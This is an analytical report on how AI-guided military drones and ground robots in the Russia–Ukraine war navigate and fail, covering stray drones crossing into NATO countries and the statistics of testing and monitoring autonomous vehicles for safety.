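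The American manufacturer Skydio, which has sent about 1,000 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, told CSIS that its visual odometry at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras picked up too few usable features from higher up. Skydio says it has since raised the limit to 300 metres. This is the seller's own figure, and it is still low for a drone that must search a wide area.

Russia's V2U attack drone depends even more on its camera. Kohanets, in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, the drone compares live video with stored photographs of the terrain. It also searches for and selects targets. Bondar reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, while those recovered in October and November had no means of communication, so no one could control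 them after launch.

Ukraine also uses AI targeting in its Hornet drones. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a Janes analyst who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a general area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them to military targets as they find them. Developers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. The analyst does not say whether a person confirms each target, which UNITED24 Media says Ukrainian defence ministry rules require.

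These accounts describe the drones' equipment and how they are supposed to navigate, but not the rate of false matches. If a drone mistakes one valley for another and crashes, its owner may know only that it did not arrive. A drone that strays into a NATO country, as one did in Estonia in May 2026, is more likely to be reported publicly.

### Ground robots with supplies and wounded

Ground robots carry supplies to the front and wounded soldiers back, and they do far more work there than their publicity as weapons suggests. President Zelensky said in April 2026 that Ukraine's ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, about 240 a day. He gave the figure while announcing that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry.

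Few of those missions provide evidence about learned perception, because "uncrewed" often means a person is driving by radio. In a similar attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, which involved dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones, operators controlled them all remotely. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to put autonomous navigation into ground vehicles. The Estonian-built THeMIS, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among the vehicles in use in Ukraine, has autonomous navigation, but its operators may not use the feature on every trip.

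The American company Forterra sells self-driving software for military vehicles. Its spokesperson told Military Times that the company had completed 88 casualty evacuations in Ukraine. The newspaper also reports, without naming a source, that Forterra's software is on more than 200 vehicles in active service. Both figures come from an article about a new vehicle the company was showing at a trade exhibition, and neither shows how far the software drove by itself. The 88 evacuations could have been self-driven, remotely driven or a mixture.

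The figure of 88 covers only completed missions, as do DARPA's totals for RACER. It would exclude a robot that slid into a crater on the way to a wounded soldier, or one that a Russian drone destroyed. Evacuation is a demanding test of perception because the vehicle has to approach people who may be lying on the ground, then carry a patient whom a hard stop or a rollover could kill.

### Cases where the software may have erred

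The best-documented case is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station. Kramer (2026) reported it for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe no person was steering. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of such drones. The computer from the attack was not encrypted, so they could read its stored terrain pictures and the code specifying which kinds of target to attack.

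The Insider adds that developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded close by, without reaching the tanks.

A perception failure may have caused this collision, but the evidence is inconclusive. The software may have missed the building, it may have had no obstacle avoidance, or the drone may have detected the building but been unable to turn in time. Someone had sent an armed drone to a petrol station, so the deaths were not an accident. With perfect perception, the drone might have reached the propane tanks and killed more people.

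The findings come from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence of autonomy is fairly strong, because the missing antennas, the stored pictures and the code all support it. There is less evidence for the account of the failed turn.

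The evidence from an earlier case is weaker. Bondar relays a report that seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves. However, V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the drones. If the software did choose the target, its detector may have worked correctly, because a model can recognise people and vehicles without being able to tell whether they are military.

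The main evidence for a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 is the account that drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave New Scientist. He said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no communications link or video feed, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Pilots then sent other drones to look and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats the claim with caution and calls the mission a one-off. An inspection afterwards can show what the drones hit, but not what they mistook for a target or failed to notice.

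Civilian deaths alone are poor evidence of a perception error, because a human operator may have chosen to attack civilians. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in and near Kherson that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. Videos showed that the operators knew what they were attacking.

General warnings about decoys, fog and snow are easier to find than documented accidents. CSIS lists all three as limits on target recognition and notes that both armies use inflatable tanks and false guns. It also reports that the software can spot decoys that fool people, but developers have to keep retraining it as the decoys change, so such a claim may be out of date within a few months. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that an error during a 200 km autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.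 His concern is reasonable, but he was describing a possible accident rather than one that had happened.

### Why combat hides failures

When a one-way drone explodes, it usually destroys its computer and the evidence of any mistakes. Its last images may never reach the operator if the link has already failed. Investigators could study the drones in Zaporizhzhia because some warheads did not go off. Drones whose warheads fail may differ from those that work, so even a large collection of wrecks could be a biased sample.

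Secrecy also limits what is known. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it, which also keeps outsiders from learning why a captured drone missed. Each side has reason to publicize its own hits and the other side's atrocities. Manufacturers may announce abilities that never reach the front. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted swarms of cooperating drones from 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it had fielded any, and her Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm their use.

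Success with one-way drones is also weak evidence that a vehicle can drive safely among people. An early Molniya reportedly cost about $300. If one in four misses, each hit costs $400 on average, so the army can accept the misses and launch more. A supply robot that made 20 trips a day through its own side's positions, and failed to notice a person in its path on one trip in 1,000, would hit someone about every 50 days. It would also have to find every obstacle itself for hours at a time, while a drone's lock-on module follows one object that a pilot has already picked out.

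Supply robots could provide much better evidence than attack drones, because many of them return with their logs. At 22,000 missions in three months, even if the robots drove themselves on only a small share, they would soon do more driving than most of the published trials included.

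## The record of uncrewed military vehicles crossing borders

A drone that strays into another country usually leaves more evidence than one that explodes on its target. Police there can collect the wreckage, and the government has to explain the crossing to its voters. Investigators can often tell from the wreckage who built the drone and what it carried, but much less often why it left its route.

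### Iran, Croatia and Poland

In December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, near the town of Kashmar, about 225 km from the Afghan border. The drone was largely intact. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan first said that operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan, which would mean the drone had crossed the border by accident. American officials later told reporters anonymously that the CIA had been using the drone to spy on Iran. If so, it was lost by accident after being sent across the border deliberately.

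The two governments also disagreed about the cause. American officials blamed a malfunction, while an Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the control link and then used false GPS signals to make the drone land in Iran. Outside experts doubted this, partly because military GPS signals are encrypted and much harder to fake than civilian ones. Neither government has published the drone's logs.

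In a better-documented case, a Tu-141 crashed near a university campus in Zagreb, Croatia, on 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Tu-141 is a Soviet reconnaissance drone from the 1970s that flies a programmed route. Euronews (2022) reported that this one weighed six tonnes and had apparently drifted out of Ukraine and across Romania and Hungary. According to *Banožić*, the Croatian government's account of the defence minister's first statement, it spent seven minutes in Croatian airspace at 700 km/h. At that speed, it flew about 80 km over the country. The explosion hurt nobody but caused about $86,000 of damage to 96 vehicles.

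Croatian investigators found that the drone's main parachute had not connected properly during an automatic landing, according to N1's *Prosecutor's office* (2022). The drone carried an aerial bomb, so someone had converted the reconnaissance aircraft into a weapon. The parachute fault explains the hard impact, but not why the drone was over Zagreb. Investigators could not recover data from the damaged flight recorder, and the prosecutor could not say whether the city had been the target. One wing had a red star under its yellow and blue paint, which fits either a Ukrainian drone from Soviet stocks or an attempt to make one look Ukrainian.

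About 20 Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, and governments dispute whether the incursion was deliberate. Polish and allied aircraft shot down several of the drones. The best-known damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki, and Polish newspapers later attributed that damage to a missile from a Polish fighter. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the incursion was not a mistake. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland, and Belarus said drones had gone off course because of jamming.

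The large number of drones is weaker evidence for the Polish view than it seems. Twenty crossings in one night would be very unlikely if each drone had gone astray independently, but the same jamming can send many drones off course together. The drones' stored flight plans could settle the question, if investigators recovered any, but no government has published them.

Smaller incidents happened before and after. Military Times reported that two Russian Gerbera drones entered Lithuania from Belarus in July 2025, and that one, carrying about 2 kg of explosives, reached a military training ground about 100 km inside the country. In August, fragments of a Ukrainian drone were found in southern Estonia after a night of strikes on Russia.

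### Three countries in 48 hours

In March 2026 Ukraine attacked Primorsk and Ust-Luga, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Some targets in this campaign were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory, and the shortest routes to them pass close to the Baltic states. Between the night of 23 March and the morning of 25 March, drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

The first drone crashed in Lithuania's Varėna district after flying over Belarus. The second entered Latvia from Russia and exploded in the Krāslava region at about 2:30 a.m. on a Wednesday, about ten minutes after radar detected it. Egils Leščinskis, a senior Latvian officer, told reporters that it had most likely veered off course or encountered electronic interference. Police removed the wreckage the next day for a criminal investigation, according to the Latvian National Armed Forces' *Work at the site of the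 crashed drone in Latvia* (2026).

At 3:43 a.m. a third drone crossed from Russia into Estonia and hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. It hurt nobody and did not affect the station's output. The government held an emergency session and sent a national alert without specifying which region was in danger. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, said the drone had carried explosives and was either an attack drone or a decoy. The head of the security service confirmed it was Ukrainian.

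Major General Riivo Valge told Estonian television that the drone most likely hit the chimney by chance, but that the investigation would have to establish whether it had strayed or someone had guided it there (ERR News' *EDF commander*). By late November, no published result had settled the question.

### The Finnish crashes and the one full inquiry

On 29 March two drones crashed near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland. A Finnish fighter pilot had identified one in the air as a Ukrainian AN196, also called the Lyutyi, but held fire to avoid harm on the ground, according to The Star's *Finland reports territorial violation by drones, at least one from Ukraine* (2026). That drone came down with its warhead unexploded. Finnish authorities found four drones in March and April, all of the same type, carrying explosives and in rural areas. None caused injuries or damaged property.

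Finland then published a cause, which is rare. On 9 September its police and border guard announced that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course. The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* identifies the weather as wind. ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026) reports that investigators examined the wreckage, analysed observation data and exchanged information with other countries, including Ukraine. The prosecutor found no grounds for criminal charges.

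This is the best-supported explanation for any of the crossings, because independent records of the jamming match the time and place. However, the agencies announced their conclusion without flight data, and some of their information came from Ukraine, which would rather attribute the crossing to jamming than to a mistake by its own planners. The agencies also did not name who was jamming, although Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său* presents the finding as confirmation that Russia did it. Russia very likely was responsible, given where the interference was.

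A drone without satellite navigation cannot measure how far the wind is carrying it. Primorsk is roughly 50 km from the Finnish border, and a wind of 8 metres a second would carry a drone that far in about an hour and three quarters. A drone that does not detect that it has reached Primorsk and keeps flying at 40 metres a second can cover the same distance in 21 minutes.

### A government falls in Latvia

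On 7 May several drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one hit empty fuel tanks at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, near the Russian border. For several days Latvian officials avoided confirming whose drones these were, although they reportedly had evidence, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Ukraine eventually confirmed that the drones were its own and apologised.

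The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa lost her majority as a result, and on 14 May she announced that she would resign too. The drones set off the crisis, but the Kyiv Independent attributes the collapse partly to existing tensions in the coalition over national security. The physical damage was slight. A crossing can evidently bring down a government without hurting anyone, if the public thinks that officials detected it too late or were not open about it.

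Twelve days later, on 19 May, a Romanian fighter based in Lithuania shot down a drone over two villages near Põltsamaa in central Estonia, the first shoot-down over the country. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said it was most likely a Ukrainian drone that jamming had diverted, WTOP reported. He asked Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", according to an Associated Press report published by KURV. The next day, people in Vilnius sheltered in underground car parks while the Lithuanian military searched for an unidentified drone.

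Finland went on alert on 15 May, when the authorities expected a drone to head for the coast between Helsinki and Porvoo, where there is an oil refinery. They scrambled fighters and rerouted flights at Helsinki airport and ships in the gulf, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. During another attack on Primorsk that month, Finnish jets and helicopters followed two stray drones but did not shoot because the Russian border was so close.

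### From June to November

Drones kept crossing borders after the spring, and militaries kept shooting at them. French fighters destroyed one over Latvia in June. In Estonia, people found a drone in Rõuge municipality on 3 June and debris from another near Aakre on 24 August. Nobody could establish when the Aakre drone had arrived.

On the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during a Ukrainian attack on north-western Russia. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, reported that people in all three countries were warned to take shelter, including in Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. NATO fighters tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). One drone flew over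 Lithuania and Latvia before reaching the Krabi area of Estonia.

On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia near the Russian border. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the intruder. Estonia issued warnings in six counties the same morning.

Estonia's new defence minister, Martin Herem, then published a count for the year, reported in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Thirty-nine Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days, and most had stayed for only minutes. Six had come down in the country, including the one the Romanian pilot destroyed. The true number of crossings may be higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

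Herem compared the 39 drones that entered Estonia with the "thousands" that had attacked Russian targets nearby. The share was about 2 per cent if 2,000 drones attacked and about 0.5 per cent if 8,000 did. He took the low share as a sign that Ukraine was not using Estonian airspace on purpose, since deliberate use would presumably involve many more drones. The inference is reasonable, but a low share is equally compatible with planners accepting a small risk of crossing in return for a safer route.

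Drones cross only on nights when many are flying, so crossings would cluster to some extent even if each drone failed independently. The clustering on 12 days might also reflect a shared cause, such as one night's jamming or wind. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of flights each night.

### Boats and underwater vehicles

The public record is thinner at sea, and some of the best-known cases are seizures in which the vehicle may not have crossed a border. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater glider about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines, while the glider's mother ship was trying to recover it. China returned it five days later. In 2022 Iranian ships briefly took three small American sail-driven drones, one in the Persian Gulf and two in the Red Sea. Iran called the drones a danger to shipping. In each case the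 United States said its vehicle had been in international waters.

In December 2020 an Indonesian fisherman found an underwater glider near Selayar Island, well inside Indonesian waters. It was a little over two metres long, and analysts thought it resembled China's Sea Wing, a research glider that could also serve a navy. No government claimed it, and nobody established whether it had drifted there or been sent. In 2025 fishermen off Trabzon in Turkey found a drone boat that news reports identified as a Ukrainian Magura, a type used for attacks. Why it was there is also unknown.

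Drift is a particularly plausible explanation for gliders. A glider moves by changing its buoyancy rather than with a propeller, travels at perhaps 0.3 metres a second, and can receive satellite signals only at the surface. A current of 0.5 metres a second would carry it about 43 km in a day if it did not steer against the current, and about 17 km if it steered directly against it the whole time. A glider can therefore drift into foreign waters even when its position estimate is accurate.

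### How well each cause is established

| Case | Stated cause | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | Malfunction (United States) or jamming and spoofing (Iran) | Low, and the crossing may have been deliberate |
| Tu-141, Zagreb, 2022 | Parachute fault | High for the crash; no stated cause for the route |
| Russian drones, Poland, 2025 | Intent (Poland) or jamming (Belarus) | Low |
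| Krāslava, Latvia, March 2026 | Veered off course or electronic interference | Low; an early statement |
| Auvere, Estonia, March 2026 | Probably interference, then a chance hit | Moderate |
| Four drones, Finland, March and April 2026 | Jamming and wind | Fairly high |
| Rēzekne, Latvia, May 2026 | Russian interference (Ukraine) | Moderate; no published inquiry |
| Shoot-down, Estonia, 19 May 2026 | Jamming | Moderate; a same-day assessment |
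| Krabi, Estonia, 11 November 2026 | None | None |

Jamming is the most common explanation for the 2026 crossings and the best supported. Merilo cited noticeable GPS interference around the time of the Auvere strike, and Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, pointed to Russia's strong jamming even before his country's inquiry began. But jamming is so frequent in the region that it will coincide with many crossings whether or not it caused them. The Finnish investigators could check this explanation against the wreckage, but when a drone crosses a corner of Estonia and leaves, officials have at most a radar track.

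Small navigation errors can grow over a long flight, but only after a drone has lost satellite navigation, for example because of jamming or a faulty receiver.

Herem also listed human or technical errors in a drone's settings and damage from Russian air defences. A drone with a bent control surface might curve away from its route even if its position estimate is still accurate. Officials may underestimate these causes because they are harder to detect from outside than jamming, which receivers across the region can record.

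The route also matters, because a drone that passes 5 km from a border needs a much smaller error to cross it than one that passes 50 km away. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said in May that Ukraine had to be more precise. Ukrainian planners have a military reason to stay near the border. Herem noted that Russia avoids firing towards Estonia, which makes drones along the frontier difficult to shoot down. This does not show that Ukraine chose its routes for that reason, and Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately planned any through Estonian airspace. Russia claims that the Baltic states have opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. All three deny it, and Russia has produced no evidence.

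### Did Russia redirect the drones on purpose?

Heorhii Tykhyi, the spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry, said that Russia was steering drones into the Baltic states "on purpose", The Kyiv Independent reported. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, also called the redirection deliberate. Estonian and Finnish officials have mostly claimed only that Russian interference sent the drones off course. In March, Western officials described the incidents as accidents, and Military Times wrote that it was unclear whether Russia was aiming the drones or only defending its ports.

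Deliberately sending drones into Estonia would require spoofing, because jamming alone cannot aim a drone. Near Ust-Luga, a false position 30 km too far east could make a drone fly far enough west to enter Estonia. But an air-defence officer who only wanted drones to miss the port could send the same signals. Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center, who has helped to trace Russian interference, says its purpose is to protect against drones.

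Even proof of spoofing would therefore not prove intent. Stronger evidence would be an intercepted order, or a recording that showed the false position changing to lead drones towards a particular place across the border. Neither has become public. The Finnish finding of jamming and wind counts slightly against deliberate redirection in those four cases, since someone steering the drones would not have needed wind. But Russia has gained from the crossings, which have strained relations between Ukraine and its closest supporters, so it has little reason to prevent more of them, even if it did not plan the earlier ones.

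If Russia did lure the drones over the border, the crossings were sabotage, not accidents, and better navigation software would defend against an attack.

### Learned perception as a suspect

No published inquiry finding on these crossings lists learned perception as a cause. The Finnish investigators blamed jamming and weather, and the Croatian investigators blamed a parachute. Romania's Ministry of National Defence published unusually specific findings on a Russian Geran-2 attack drone that hit a flat in the city of Galați. The electronics listed in its *Press release No. 112* indicate a Kometa satellite-navigation system, but they do not explain the drone's route.

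Herem came closest to blaming a trained model. The day after the Auvere strike, then a retired general, he offered several theories in ERR News' *Former EDF chief*. One was that Ukraine had sent the drone to attack a chimney in Russia, but it had strayed and its image recognition had picked out the Estonian chimney instead. He raised this only as a possibility and left the matter to investigators. When he listed likely causes in November, as minister, he did not mention image recognition.

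Even if he was right in March, the recognition software would explain only why the drone hit the chimney. Some other error must already have brought it to Estonia. A sensible safeguard would have let the software search for a target only near the planned coordinates, but if the drone's position estimate was wrong, it could still have searched in the wrong country.

The absence of a finding is weak evidence that perception played no part. Few of these cases have had a full public inquiry, and a false match might leave no trace in a damaged computer. But many of the drones may have had no trained navigation software that could fail.

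### Would image-based navigation have prevented the crossings?

Camera-based navigation might have prevented the crossings into Finland. Jamming does not affect a camera, and a drone that can match the ground to stored pictures does not drift with the wind for long. On test flights at heights of 60 to 150 metres, Sharma's system had an error of about 3 metres. A drone with that accuracy would have stayed out of Finland even if its planned route passed within a kilometre of the border.

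The conditions were much harder than in those tests, however. The jamming Finland detected was over the Gulf of Finland, where a camera has only water to compare with its stored pictures until the drone reaches an island or the coast. The Krāslava and Auvere drones arrived in the dark, so an ordinary camera would have seen little, and the stored pictures might not have matched the late-winter ground. A thermal camera would help at night, but Allen and Greeff's good results with one relied on maps they had made the same day.

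Image matching could also cause crossings. A drone that mistakes one stretch of forest or shoreline for another may turn towards a border with a confident position estimate, and a geofence would not stop it. Whether image matching reduces crossings overall depends on how often this happens. If there were 39 crossings in 4,000 flights and image matching would have prevented 30 of them, 9 would remain. False matches that sent one flight in 1,000 over a border would add 4, for a total of 13. At one in 100, they would add 40, for a total of 49. The number of crossings added would equal the number prevented at about one in 133.

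No public data shows how often operational drones actually cross borders. Even if drones became more accurate, the number of crossings could stay the same, because planners could send them closer to the border.

A timer, which needs no perception, could protect against some accidents by bringing a drone down once it has flown well past its expected arrival time. At 40 metres a second, a ten-minute allowance would limit the overshoot to 24 km, less than half the distance from Primorsk to Finland. The drone might fall on a Russian village instead, and the timer would do nothing about a sideways error earlier in the flight.

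### The crews at Farsi Island

People also cross borders by mistake. On 12 January 2016, two US Navy patrol boats travelling from Kuwait to Bahrain with ten sailors aboard entered Iranian waters near Farsi Island. One boat's engine failed there, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards seized both boats. They released the crews the next day.

The Navy's investigation found that the boats had left their planned route soon after setting out, to take a shorter one. The crews saw the island but did not realise that it was Iranian, which a camera could not have shown them. Investigators also blamed poor preparation and weak supervision by commanders ashore.

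Software would probably have done better that day, because an autopilot does not take unplanned short cuts and a correctly drawn geofence would have sounded an alarm as long as satellite navigation was working. The same geofence could have been useless off Ust-Luga in March 2026, because jamming had removed the position it depends on. A crew in that situation could have slowed down, radioed for help or compared the coast with a chart.

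The Navy's well-known mistake in 2016 cannot be turned into an error rate, because the Navy has not published the number of patrols that stayed on course. Estonia's rough figure of 0.5 to 2 per cent comes from one-way drones under heavy jamming, which no Navy crew faced that year. Crewed incidents are easier to investigate in one respect, because crews can usually explain afterwards what they thought they were doing. The Navy could interview all ten sailors, while the only record of the Zagreb flight was in a flight recorder that nobody could read.

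## How much testing and monitoring would show a vehicle safe

An army testing its own vehicles can record both accidents and hours driven, but serious accidents are rare enough that many trials end without one. The hours driven in those trials still put an upper limit on how often serious accidents are likely to happen.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a vehicle fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is:

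chance of no failure = e^(−λn)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is 2.996, so:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

Twenty self-driving supply trucks that each operate 4 hours a day, 250 days a year, drive a total of 20,000 hours a year. If none has a serious accident in the first year, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is 3 / n, where n is the number of hours driven. That is one serious accident every 6,667 hours, or three a year for this fleet, so a year without a serious accident can't rule out a rate that high. One serious accident in the first year would raise the bound to about 4.7 / n, or 4.7 accidents a year.

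Published military trials are much shorter. RACER's 2023 testing at Fort Irwin totaled 24.6 hours. Even with no interventions, that would have ruled out only failure rates higher than one every 8 hours.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

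Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Evidence about minor accidents comes faster because they are more common. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a vehicle's crash rate is no higher.

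Testers can learn more per hour by staging dangerous situations. If they put a dummy in the vehicle's path 300 times, in varied places and poses, and the vehicle stops every time, the same formula puts the chance of hitting the next one below about 1 per cent. The army would still need to know how often its trucks will meet someone lying in the track, and whether the dummies resemble real people closely enough to test the detector.

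### When earlier evidence stops counting

The 3 / n formula applies only if the failure rate stays constant, and new software may change that rate. Retraining a model can fix one error and introduce another in a scene nobody thought to check. If engineers retrain the trucks' model every week, the fleet collects only 400 hours on each version, and after a week without accidents the formula's upper limit is one accident every 133 hours. The older hours still count as evidence when the change is small, but no simple formula shows how much. Engineers can check for old errors by running the new version on stored recordings, though this has the same limits as any recorded test.

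New terrain causes a similar problem. If only 200 of the 20,000 hours were in snow, the bound for snow is one accident every 67 hours, a hundred times weaker than the bound for the whole year. An average can also hide differences between places. In a study of about 50 million miles, reported in The Drive's *Waymo’s self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers*, Waymo's driverless taxis crashed 68 per cent less often per mile than human drivers overall, but 4 per cent more often in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS, the insurers' institute that did the study, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive.

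An opponent also undermines the formula. A scene that fools the detector may be rare in trials, but enemy soldiers who discover it can recreate it on every road. A fault that would have caused one accident in a million kilometres may then cause one on every trip. No amount of peacetime driving can measure that risk. Testers can ask a separate team to attack the vehicle's perception, but the result depends on how inventive the team is.

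Armies also tend to run few tests. Mobility Engineering's *Adapting U.S. Army Acquisition to Ensure the Reliability and Safety* (2023), written by analysts at an army research centre, warns that limited testing worsens the problems of vehicles controlled by a mix of people, ordinary machinery and AI.

### Fourteen missed frames

One missed frame seldom causes a crash, because the tracker keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, consider a car approaching a stopped car. They assume that the tracker drops the stopped car after nine missed frames in a row and that five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, these 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

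If the detector misses the stopped car in 10 per cent of frames, and each miss is independent of the last, the chance of 14 misses in a row is 0.1^14, or one in 100 trillion. Such a sequence would occur on average about once in 300,000 years of driving.

Real misses cluster, because whatever hides an object in one frame, such as glare or a camouflage net, will probably hide it in the next. Suppose the detector still misses the object in 10 per cent of frames overall, but is more likely to miss it if it missed it in the frame before. The chance of 14 misses in a row is then 0.1 × q^13, where q is the chance that a miss is followed by another miss.

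| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 82,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 39 |

Salvi and colleagues put an upper limit of 23 per cent on the share of frames in which their detector misses the stopped car. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row at that rate would be about one in a billion. They instead assumed that every miss causes a crash, which gives a crash about every 2.2 km if there is a stopped car every 500 metres. The two assumptions produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 200 million, and only data on how long misses last could narrow the gap.

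Clustering also reduces the evidence in a test. If researchers record 14,000 frames during 100 approaches to a stopped car, they have closer to 100 tests than 14,000.

### One model in every truck

Human drivers make different mistakes, but trucks that run the same trained model share its blind spots. Suppose fifty drivers each have a 2 per cent chance of failing to see a car under an unfamiliar net. On average one of them hits the car, and the chance that all fifty do is practically zero. If fifty self-driving trucks instead share a model that has a 2 per cent chance of failing to see cars under a new kind of net, the average is still one collision per kind of net. But on average all fifty trucks hit the car under one kind of net in fifty, and none do under the other 49.

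Because the trucks share a model, the second truck in a convoy is a poor check on the first, and the fleet's test record is weaker evidence of safety. If the twenty supply trucks all drove the same route in the same weather, their 20,000 hours may contain little more variety than one truck's 1,000. For faults that depend on the scenery, that would support a bound no better than one accident every 333 hours. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, but a test done entirely in summer would not include driving in snow.

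An enemy who captures one truck can study its model and look for a pattern that would cause errors across the whole fleet. But a single software update can correct a fault in every truck, which an army cannot do with its drivers. Using several models would make simultaneous failures less likely, although models trained on similar images may still share many errors.

### Monitors that predict errors from conditions

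Since testing will miss some faults, designers add run-time monitors. Salvi and colleagues built one that uses the conditions around a car to predict whether its detector is likely to fail. They ran the detector on thousands of street photographs and recorded each one's weather, place, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, and whether the detector had missed anything.

Their software then sorted the photographs into ten groups with similar conditions and learned a rule for each. One rule, for example, predicts errors on dark city streets at night with poor contrast. The rules are fuzzy, which means that a scene can partly belong to a group:

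membership = 1 / (1 + d² / s²)

Here d is the difference between the scene and the group's typical conditions, and s is the spread within the group. Membership is 0.5 when d equals s and 0.2 when d is twice s. A person can read these rules, unlike the detector's weights. Two of the ten groups predicted errors, so the researchers did not allow the car to drive itself in those conditions. The monitor then had to catch the remaining errors.

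On new photographs, they compared it with other monitors and with random guessing. The figures for dangerous misses are shares of all the photographs:

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses left | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
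| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, although Salvi and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract that it increased safety more than other monitors did. They argue that little was left to catch once they had excluded the bad conditions. That does not explain the monitor's results in a wider test that counted every missed object, where it caught errors in under 2 per cent of photographs and failed to catch errors in about 40 per cent.

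The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, but it would have rejected good output in three out of four photographs, so a truck that relied on it would hardly move. These percentages are also based on very few cases, since half a per cent of the photographs is only about eleven.

### Finding the cause of a fault

A warning is more useful if it includes the cause of the problem. If there is mud on one lens, the vehicle should use another camera, but in fog it should slow down. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, tried to identify the cause without adding sensors. They mention a Japanese lunar lander that hit the Moon hard in June 2025 after its laser range finder gave wrong altitudes.

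Their method begins with six simple measurements, including the number of distinctive points in the image, the number that stay in the same place from frame to frame, and the sharpness of the picture. For each possible fault, simulations predict what these measurements would show from the vehicle's current position. The software compares the predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault:

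new probability = old probability × chance of the results under that fault / the same product summed over all faults

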